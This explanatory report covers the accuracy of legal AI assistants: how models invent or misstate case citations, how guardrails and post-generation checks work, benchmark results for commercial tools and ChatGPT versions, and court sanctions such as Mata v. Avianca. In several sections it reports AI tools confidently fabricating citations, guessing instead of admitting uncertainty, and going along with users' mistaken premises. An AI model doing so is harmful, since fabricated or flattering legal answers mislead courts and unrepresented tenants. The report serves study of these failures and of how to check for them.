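# Legal AI assistants without guardrails or fact-checkers: the risks of unchecked output and the case for verifying it

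## How a legal assistant answers, and where its answers can be checked

A legal AI assistant is a program that answers legal questions or drafts legal documents in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Lawyers already use such tools to answer questions about the law of different jurisdictions, find the legal issues in a client's case and draft agreements (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, 2025). People without lawyers use them to find out what their rights are (*CanLegalRAGBench*, 2026).

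A model's output can read well and still be wrong. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean false or unsupported content presented as fact. Developers can add a guardrail, which is any component outside the model that checks, blocks or changes its input or output. Without one, the user receives unfiltered output, the text exactly as the model produced it. Post-generation verification is the narrower practice of checking the output before anyone relies on it. How much it matters depends on which errors the checks can catch and which the user could have caught without them.

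### The parts of a citation

Lawyers support a statement about the law by citing the statute or court decision behind it. The example here is a D.C. Circuit decision about rent. Its full citation is *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.*, 428 F.2d 1071, 1082–83 (D.C. Cir. 1970).

| Part | In this citation | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Javins v. First National Realty Corp. | The parties: Ethel Javins, a tenant, and her landlord |
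| Volume | 428 | The volume that contains the decision |
| Reporter | F.2d | The *Federal Reporter*, second series, which collects decisions of the federal appeals courts |
| First page | 1071 | The page on which the decision begins |
| Pinpoint | 1082–83 | The exact pages that support the writer's statement |
| Court | D.C. Cir. | The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| Year | 1970 | The year of the decision |

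A reader can find the case on a library shelf or in an online database with only the volume, reporter and first page, as Dingledy explains in *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, a guide from the William & Mary law library. Because one opinion contains many statements, the pinpoint gives the page where a particular statement appears. In the reporter's printing of the D.C. Circuit opinion, the main holding, on pages 1072 and 1073, is that leases of city homes under the District's housing code carry an implied warranty of habitability, a promise read into the lease by law that the landlord will keep the home fit to live in. The instructions for working out how much rent a tenant owes come about ten pages later. Pinpoints also depend on the reporter, because several reporters may print the same case, and the same passage then has a different page number in each, according to Vanderbilt University's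 library guide.

A precedent is an earlier decision that courts follow in later cases with similar facts. Lawyers call this principle *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. Solanki's *What is stare decisis in simple terms?* explains that courts follow the courts above them and normally follow their own past decisions. The D.C. Court of Appeals applied the principle in *Chibs v. Fisher* (2008), where a tenant had lived with rats, bad wiring and a flooded basement, and the trial court had excused all of the rent. The appeals court cited pages 1082–83 of *Javins*, a 1970 decision, for the rule that a trial court must decide whether housing code violations existed during the period and what part of the rent, if any, the tenant still owes. It then upheld the trial court's order.

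Courts care so much about accurate citations because a judge who relies on an invented case applies a rule that no court ever adopted. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compare using a fabricated or misrepresented citation to winning a case with made-up law.

### Why a fluent citation can be false

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. None of these steps involves looking up a case. The correct citation for *Javins* is 428 F.2d 1071, but the model could also produce 428 F.2d 1017, which has the same form.

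Liu and colleagues give a real specimen from a model's output: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Every part is in its proper place. Volume 995 does have a case starting at page 348, but that case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), training to predict the next token favours fluency and plausibility over accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that word-by-word prediction is not in itself the cause of the errors. They imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its error rate on the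 test, minus some correction terms that are often small. A model can do well on the test when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but not when they follow none.

Birthdays are their example of a fact without a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Case citations seem to be the same sort of fact. Nothing about a rent dispute in Washington implies that the report of it starts on page 1071, and although a landmark case appears many times in the training text, an obscure one may appear once or never. This is a reason for caution about the shift toward less-cited cases that Liu and colleagues found. Early ChatGPT models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations, but for the later GPT-4o models the median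 fell as low as 105. The later models' cases were perhaps better suited to the argument, but they were also less familiar and harder to verify.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the second stage of training discourages that, because developers tune their models to do well on tests scored like school exams. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average.

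### One question, from prompt to reader

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks a legal assistant, "Can I withhold rent until my landlord fixes it?" The right answer depends on where the tenant lives. In the District of Columbia, *Javins* made the duty to pay rent depend on the landlord's duty to keep the home habitable, though the D.C. Circuit added that one or two minor violations do not count and that a trial court may have the tenant pay the rent into court during the case. In Texas the answer is no. A tenant there who illegally withholds rent could owe the landlord one month's rent plus $500 and attorney's fees, according to the Texas State Law Library's *My landlord won't make repairs. Can I deduct or withhold rent?* Elsewhere the answer may be yes, but with a condition that is easy to leave out. Many states require the tenant to deposit the withheld rent with a court or in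 an escrow account, according to the legal publisher Nolo.

The general pattern of American law is a poor guide to this question. The National Housing Law Project's *Research Memo re 50 State Survey of the Warranty of Habitability* records that by 2012 every state except Arkansas recognised some implied warranty of habitability. A model that has learned this broad rule could easily give a tenant in Houston a confident yes.

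A legal assistant can first check the question, before the model receives it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page about the company's software for building guardrails, calls this check an input rail. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can reject a question or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. A legal assistant could also ask at this point which state the tenant lives in.

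Most legal assistants then add a step called retrieval, in which the system fetches real documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Zheng and colleagues justify this step on the grounds that models hallucinate and that the law keeps changing while the knowledge stored in a trained model stays fixed. The developer splits a collection of statutes and cases into passages. A search program scores each passage against the question, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and pastes the top few into the prompt.

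Finding the right passage is hard because tenants and legislators use different words. A tenant writes about a broken heater, while the relevant statute may use terms like "habitability" and "abatement". Zheng and colleagues built a test from 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US jurisdictions, with a pool of about 1.8 million statute passages to search. The overlap in wording between the questions and the correct statutes was about a third of that between questions and their sources in Natural Questions, a general test of the same kind. The retrieved documents are therefore the second place for a check, where a filter could discard passages that come from the wrong state or have been repealed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reports that retrieval tends to replace invented cases with real documents, which the answer cites incompletely or for a time when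 they did not apply.

The model now drafts an answer from the question and the passages. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of such systems into two groups. Either the search misses the relevant provision, or the model has the provision but misreads it, for example by misunderstanding an exception. A check on the finished text can look for both before the answer reaches the tenant. The check needs the question as well as the answer, because a reply like "Yes, you can" means nothing without the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) accordingly defines an output guardrail as a judge of the question and answer together.

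Last comes the human reader, who may be a lawyer reviewing a draft, a clerk reading a filing, or only the tenant.

### Four ways to check the finished text

A rule-based check is a fixed test that needs no model judgment. For example, a program can look up 428 F.2d 1071 in a database and compare the case names to see whether the citation exists as written. A claim check tests whether the cited source supports the statement attached to it. The usual method, which *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes, is to extract each claim from an answer and compare it with the retrieved text.

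A safety classifier, such as a toxicity classifier, is a model that labels text as acceptable or harmful to show to anyone, based on a list of categories like threats or hate speech. It does not check whether the text states the law correctly. In human review, a person reads the answer and its sources and judges whether the answer is correct and complete for the situation at hand.

Suppose the tenant in Houston receives this answer: "Yes. Your duty to pay rent depends on your landlord's duty to keep the home habitable", with a correct citation to *Javins*. The case exists, so the answer passes the lookup. The wording is polite, and the opinion ties rent to repairs, so a claim check that compares only the sentence and the source will probably pass it too. Only someone who knows that the tenant lives in Texas, or a check that compares jurisdictions, would catch that the answer could cost the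 tenant more than a month's rent.

### Training a model and checking its output

Developers can also train a model to make fewer mistakes. Training changes how likely the model is to produce any given answer, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. A check examines that particular answer, and someone other than the developer can run it. For example, a court clerk can look up the citations in a brief without knowing which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

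*Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) used a small open model to compare the approaches on 27 questions about Ontario tenancy law. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1, with half credit for the right section but the wrong subsection.

| Set-up | Score | Citations to provisions that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.00 | 81% |
| Model with extra training on tenancy citations | 0.148 | 15% |
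| Retrieval, with citations restricted to the retrieved sections | 0.44 | 0% |
| Training and retrieval together | 0.481 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the restriction and the test used the same list of provisions. With so few questions, the gap between the last two scores is noise. The large gain from training alone to retrieval is more believable, but the best version still scored below one half. For about 11 percent of the questions, the search did not return the governing section in its top ten results, and the model then tended to cite a neighbouring section. Checking only that the cited section exists would not catch this error.

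### Measuring a check

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. An algorithm can check "Cite only cases on this list", but "Do not mislead the tenant" is at the very least much harder to turn into a rule that an algorithm can check. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many acceptable answers. The proof doesn't show how often errors happen in practice, so people have to measure that.

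Suppose a set of briefs contains 200 citations, 20 of them wrong. A check flags 25 citations, of which 16 are wrong and 9 are correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the check catches: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real errors: 16 of 25, or 64 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the check wrongly flags: 9 of 180, or 5 percent.

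Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. In a set of 2,000 citations with 20 wrong ones, the same check still catches 16, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,980 correct citations, which adds 99 false alarms. Precision drops to 14 percent.

False alarms often happen because a database lookup finds no match for a correct citation. Liu and colleagues' test set includes 132 such citations, which return nothing in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, running as a citation-checking agent (a model that uses search tools over several steps), flagged 65.9 percent of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. If an assistant fails closed, meaning it withholds any answer it cannot verify, each of these false alarms keeps a correct answer from the user.

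### What lawyers, courts and people without lawyers can check

Lawyers can read an opinion and judge whether it supports a claim, and many subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases. But they often lack time, or say they do. Liu and colleagues cite several who gave courts that reason for not checking citations carefully. Judges and their clerks have the same skills, but they are the last to see a filing and have a backlog of others to read, and courts have said that they are badly placed to do this work.

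Self-represented litigants, who go to court without a lawyer, have the fewest resources for checking an answer. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) cites an estimate that as many as 90 percent of US tenants facing eviction are unrepresented in court. Such a tenant can look up *Javins* for free on CourtListener or Google Scholar, both of which Dingledy lists, and confirm in a minute that it exists. The pinpoint citation may be harder to check, because free collections sometimes lack the official page numbers. CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. Even with a database subscription, a tenant in Texas would need legal knowledge to judge whether a Washington case helps them.

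The first step, checking whether a case exists, is easier in Canada because a single free database, CanLII, holds judgments from all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal has said the check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

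## What counts as an error in legal output, and how common each kind is

A search on CanLII can confirm that a case exists, but a citation to a real case may still give the wrong name or page, misquote the case or misstate its meaning. Liu and colleagues at Princeton University sorted the false citations they found in court filings into five types.

### Five errors in a citation

| Error | What is wrong | Real example |
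|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | It matches no real case | A plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist |
| Mismatched case name | The name and the reference belong to two different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong pinpoint | The case is right, but the supporting passage is on another page | A brief cited page 67 of *Benson*, a Supreme Court decision, for something on page 68 |
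| Misquotation | The words in quotation marks do not appear in the opinion | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves", in a sentence the opinion does not contain |
| Misrepresented holding | The case is real but does not support the statement | A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words, a subject the opinion does not discuss |

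The wrong page in the third row was a human mistake. Liu and colleagues' software found it, along with more than ten other slips, in appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022. Their only example of a pinpoint problem in a recent case involves an Ohio lawyer who gave no page numbers. The court warned the lawyer that it would disregard such citations.

These human slips show that finding one of the five types of error does not prove that a machine wrote the text. The types also vary widely in seriousness. One of the old briefs misquoted "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all", which misled nobody, but a misrepresented holding can decide a case. Some types are also easier to find than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose an invented case or a mismatched name,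 but finding the other three requires the text of the opinion.

Citations to statutes go wrong in similar ways. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal AI agents, gives the example of an answer that cites Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. It also has a category for citations that name the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph.

### Errors that a correct citation can hide

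Some of the worst errors come with a citation that is correct in every part. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors from tests of commercial legal research tools in spring 2024.

One kind of error is relying on law that a court has since overruled. On a question about abortion, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The answer relied on the part of *Reynolds* that describes an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court has overturned, so a reader who checked only whether it was still good law would have missed the error.

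Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's database had marked as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be false had no citation for a reader to check.

Another kind of error is using law from the wrong place or court, as in the *Javins* answer to the tenant in Houston. Westlaw's tool also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

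Omitted limits are harder to notice because everything on the page may be nearly right. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI correctly explained that federal courts may admit a dying person's statement as evidence, then added that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but didn't mention that *Byrd* struck the law down. Tools can also omit time limits. Afane and colleagues found that one research tool answered a question about Michigan's unemployment benefits with a formula that is still printed in the state code but applies only to benefit years before October 2000.

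Strategic advice can be bad even when it states the law correctly. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a tenant in Washington that a landlord's neglect can excuse nonpayment of rent. The tenant stops paying and spends the money. The landlord then sues, and the judge orders the tenant to pay the rent into court while the case is pending. The assistant should also have told the tenant to set the rent money aside.

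Advice can also go wrong because the question contains a mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts their mistaken idea of the law and builds on it, but the paper does not measure how often this happens. Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions with a false premise, and the tools did better on these than on ordinary research questions. But a question written by lawyers to contain one clear mistake is easier to correct than a muddled account from someone facing eviction. How often legal assistants give unwise advice seems to be unknown, since the main tests score accuracy and sources, not what happens to a person who acts on the answer.

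### Hard cases for the definitions

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. An answer that states the law correctly but cites the wrong case is therefore a hallucination. Their example is "The right to same sex marriage is protected under the U.S. Constitution", followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning. The same sentence with no citation counts only as incomplete.

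An unsupportive citation makes a true answer worse because the citation is itself a claim. A lawyer who copied it into a brief would be misrepresenting *Miranda* to a judge, but a couple who only wanted to know whether they could marry would not be harmed. The definition also suits lawyers better than the public because it counts an accurate answer to only part of the question as correct. An omitted exception may therefore not count as an error unless the answer also says something false.

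An AI tool can read a real case too broadly to varying degrees. Westlaw's tool reported that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised a federal sentencing statute as unconstitutional, but the court had rejected that argument. The court had discussed an earlier Supreme Court judgment against one application of one subsection, and the tool applied that judgment to the whole statute. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) classes overgeneralising from a document supplied to the model as a hallucination, alongside plain distortion.

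Lawyers, however, routinely extend precedents to new facts, so a test that flagged every such extension would flag a good deal of ordinary advocacy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a more useful standard, under which the source must justify the claim given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the source's authority. By that standard, a lawyer in Texas could cite *Javins* as an example of how another court reasoned, but not as the rule in Texas.

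Vendors have an interest in a narrower definition of error. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it produced a real opinion by another judge, with a working citation.

Experts do not always agree on how to grade an answer, even with written definitions. When a fourth evaluator independently graded 48 of the answers in Magesh and colleagues' test, the grades matched the originals 85.4 percent of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two tools could therefore come from the grading.

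### The Princeton drafting experiment

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents citations when asked to draft a court document. They wrote prompts that could have produced real filings in which courts had found AI-generated errors. One prompt describes a woman's family finances and requests an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she pay court fees.

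The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default for free users, so a person without a lawyer would most likely have used one of them. The drafts contained over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if it matched no real case or if the case name did not match the reference.

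| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release (mid-2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% |

GPT-5.1 invented more cases than the best GPT-4o release, and the difference is too large to put down to chance (p = 0.001). Users therefore could not count on each new version to invent fewer cases than the last. The experiment does not show that models in general are getting worse, because it tested free default models from one company, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old.

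A court document usually cites many cases, so the chance that it contains at least one false citation is much higher than the error rate for a single citation. If errors were independent, a draft with 15 citations would contain at least one false citation about 64 percent of the time at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent, and about 17 percent of the time at the best GPT-4o rate. Newer models also cite more cases, and less well-known ones, in each document, so the number of false citations per draft can grow even if the rate stays the same.

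The count covers only the first two rows of the table of errors. A draft could cite a real case under its correct name, misquote it, give the wrong page and reverse its holding, and the citation would not count as an error. Liu and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound. However, the choice of prompts may have raised the rates, since they all come from filings in which AI had already failed.

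### When models have to describe the law

Error rates are much higher when researchers ask what a case decided. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on a random sample of cases from all three levels of the federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case exists to what it held and how it relates to another case. GPT-4 gave false answers 58 percent of the time, and Llama 2 88 percent. The models were more accurate on newer and more prominent cases, and their confidence did not reliably match their accuracy.

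These figures are historical, since all four models are long out of date. They also can't be compared with those from the drafting experiment, because a model writing a brief can cite cases that are common in its training text, while Dahl and colleagues chose cases at random.

If anything, the 2024 study undercounted the models' errors. For questions about a case's main holding, it looked for contradictions between two answers from the same model, which misses any mistake the model repeats. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers by hand in Westlaw. The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were right.

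*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that counts both invented sources and real sources that do not support the claim. Most of its legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. Each conversation had three turns, and a second model looked up the sources and judged up to five claims from each answer. For GPT-5.2, 46.4 percent of legal claims were false or unsupported, compared with 33.5 percent when its reasoning mode was on. Its direct predecessor, GPT-5.1, invented 6.57 percent of its citations in the Princeton test. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking only whether sources exist would miss most errors in legal text.

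The automatic judge adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human readers 87.9 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and that comparison used questions about scientific research, not law.

### Why retrieval reduces errors without ending them

Retrieval gives the model real documents to work from, so it is less likely to invent them. Fan and colleagues' results show both the benefit and its limits. The table gives the percentage of false or unsupported claims with and without web search.

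| Model | Law, no search | Law, with search | Research, no search | Research, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | 33.5 | 35.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 33.0 | 84.0 | 29.6 |

On questions about scientific papers, search reduced the share of claims for which Claude Opus 4.5 cited wrong or non-existent papers from 38.6 to 7 percent. The share of claims that the cited paper did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, which was still about four times the share with wrong or non-existent papers. On legal questions, search helped Claude much less and did not help GPT-5.2 at all. Perhaps the legal questions, many of them from bar exams, depend more on reading the law correctly than on finding it.

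Magesh and colleagues studied the same problem in products that lawyers pay for. A Thomson Reuters executive had said in early 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". The researchers wrote or adapted 162 questions and took another 40 unchanged from existing question sets. They registered all 202 publicly before the test so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular place or time, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers entered each question by hand and graded every answer themselves.

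Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 42 percent and Ask Practical Law AI about 19 percent. Ask Practical Law AI scored so low mainly because 62 percent of its answers were incomplete, as it could search only Thomson Reuters's own practice articles. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions and the other two on slightly more than a sixth, all less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a mistake.

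Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could compare them with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. A wrong answer could have several causes.

| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
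| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Legal search fails partly because finding the right material requires first identifying the legal issue. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because the question mentioned dismissal. The issue was negligence, but the search didn't include that term.

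A search based on similarity of wording also doesn't measure legal authority. An overruled opinion can match the question's wording as closely as the opinion that overruled it, or more closely.

A model can also misread the documents it retrieves. Judicial opinions contain many statements that the court does not endorse, such as the losing side's arguments. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online world Second Life, the opinion recounts the company's announcement that it would recognise users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool reported this as the court's ruling. In other answers, it stated the opposite of a holding, including one by the Supreme Court. Better search would not have helped, because the tool had already retrieved the right document.

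Magesh and colleagues found the 17 to 33 percent range using deliberately hard questions, and did not claim that lawyers would see the same rates in daily work. The products have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the test includes neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, both from 2025.

### Newer tests of commercial tools

In a March 2026 paper, Afane and colleagues tested tools from the same two companies on a narrower set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. They took the correct answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile. Westlaw AI was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for answering "yes" to every question.

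Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, often because it cited a provision on a related subject. For instance, it mistook rules on deducting child support from unemployment benefits for rules on deducting food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and found only 29 percent of the laws. A reader can catch Westlaw AI's kind of error by opening the cited statute, but has no citation to check when Lexis+ AI omits a law. Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers changed.

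The true scores are probably a little different, because the government lawyers had missed some laws themselves. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped to build, rose from 83 to 92 percent once they corrected the answer key for its results. They did not do the same for the commercial tools, but a full correction would be unlikely to raise Westlaw AI's score much. In a sample of three questions, only 5 of its 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question also lowered its score, because the researchers had to cut most of the context, but customers face the same limit.

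Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*) is much more favourable. It compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The specialist products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80. The lawyers scored 71, according to a press release on Business Wire about Alexi's results. The specialist products outscored ChatGPT by an average of 6 points at citing valid and relevant sources. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, and only ChatGPT's held steady.

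These results are good evidence that a research tool can match a lawyer on a well-posed question, but they are less informative about the risk of relying on such a tool. Each question specified the jurisdiction to search, which removes a common source of error. The lawyers gave shorter answers and may have lost marks for what they left out. The answers date from July 2025. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results, so the report cannot show whether their tools have improved since 2024.

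Reports from practice suggest that the old faults persist. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. In April 2026 a court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Neither account gives an error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes the research as a whole because each study tests particular tools on a particular task at one point in time, and the tasks differ.

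### Where current models stand

The newest figures for invented citations come from *NitiBench+* (November 2026), which asked 33 models to answer questions on Thai law from memory and checked every section they cited against the statute book. The 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented almost none. Some small open models invented up to 24 percent of their citations. Extra legal training reduced one open model's rate only modestly, from 14.9 to 11.1 percent. A developer who builds a cheap assistant on a small model therefore cannot assume that it will be as accurate as the leading models.

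Statutes are probably easier for models to cite correctly than court decisions, because there are far fewer of them and other texts constantly repeat their section numbers. When a legal annotator checked older models' answers to the Japanese bar exam, 14.8 percent of references to statutes were false or misquoted, compared with 66.9 percent of references to precedents (*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, 2026). The near-zero rates in Thailand may therefore not carry over to American case law.

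Most court decisions are little known, which probably adds to the risk of error. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, and found that the models often declined to answer when the item did not exist but tended to guess when it was real and little known.

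## What unchecked output has done in court

In 2023, courts began to receive filings that cited cases invented by AI. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late. Mata's lawyers had limited access to federal case law, so they used ChatGPT to research their response. Their brief cited seven cases that do not exist, according to Chief Judge Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later decision on the same problem.

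One of the seven decisions was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", whose citation belonged to a different case. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had also written, which contained more false citations. The fake "Varghese" opinion named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a panel member.

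In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared falsely on an opinion. He objected most to what the lawyers did after the citations were first questioned. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he wrote that they had "doubled down". He dismissed Mata's suit the same day because it was filed too late, not because of the false citations.

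Castel attached the fake opinion to his own opinion as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake opinion's full text at first, with links to other fake cases. They replaced the text with an image within a few days.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of such cases in April 2025 because there was little data on how common they were. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

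Each entry in *AI Hallucination Cases* is a court or tribunal decision. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. A decision can qualify even if the court punished no one. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, for example, the judges found that a self-represented man's authorities were fictitious and dismissed the appeal, but imposed no penalty.

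Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, and counted the American entries.

| US entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a dollar amount | 158 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers, with a named AI tool | 117 |

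About a quarter of the lawyers' entries include a dollar amount, and the median is $3,000. The AI tool is unknown in four out of five of the lawyers' entries. The tool named most often is ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. Nobody can rank the products from these entries, because they do not show how many lawyers use each product without trouble.

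The database also depends on which decisions Charlotin can find. He told Robert that he covers the United States especially well because information from its courts is easier to get. Ease of access probably affects coverage within the country too. In early June, about 720 of the American entries came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, although state courts hear far more cases. The UNC Law Library compared his total at that time, 1,058 American cases, with the number of opinions that carried a warning about false citations on Lexis (889) and Westlaw (797). His total was about a third higher than Westlaw's, although all three counts covered much the same thing.

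### Why the count fell in 2026

Robert gives the number of cases for each quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. He also doubts that the problem is major, because the total number of cases seems small to him. His doubt is more credible because he has some interest in making the problem look large, having built an automated citation checker that he offers demonstrations of.

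Other evidence fits his explanation. The leading models in *NitiBench+* invented almost no citations to Thai statutes. More people also seem to be using AI to write court documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. If AI now helps write many more filings while fewer decisions mention hallucinations, the rate of detected errors per filing has probably fallen.

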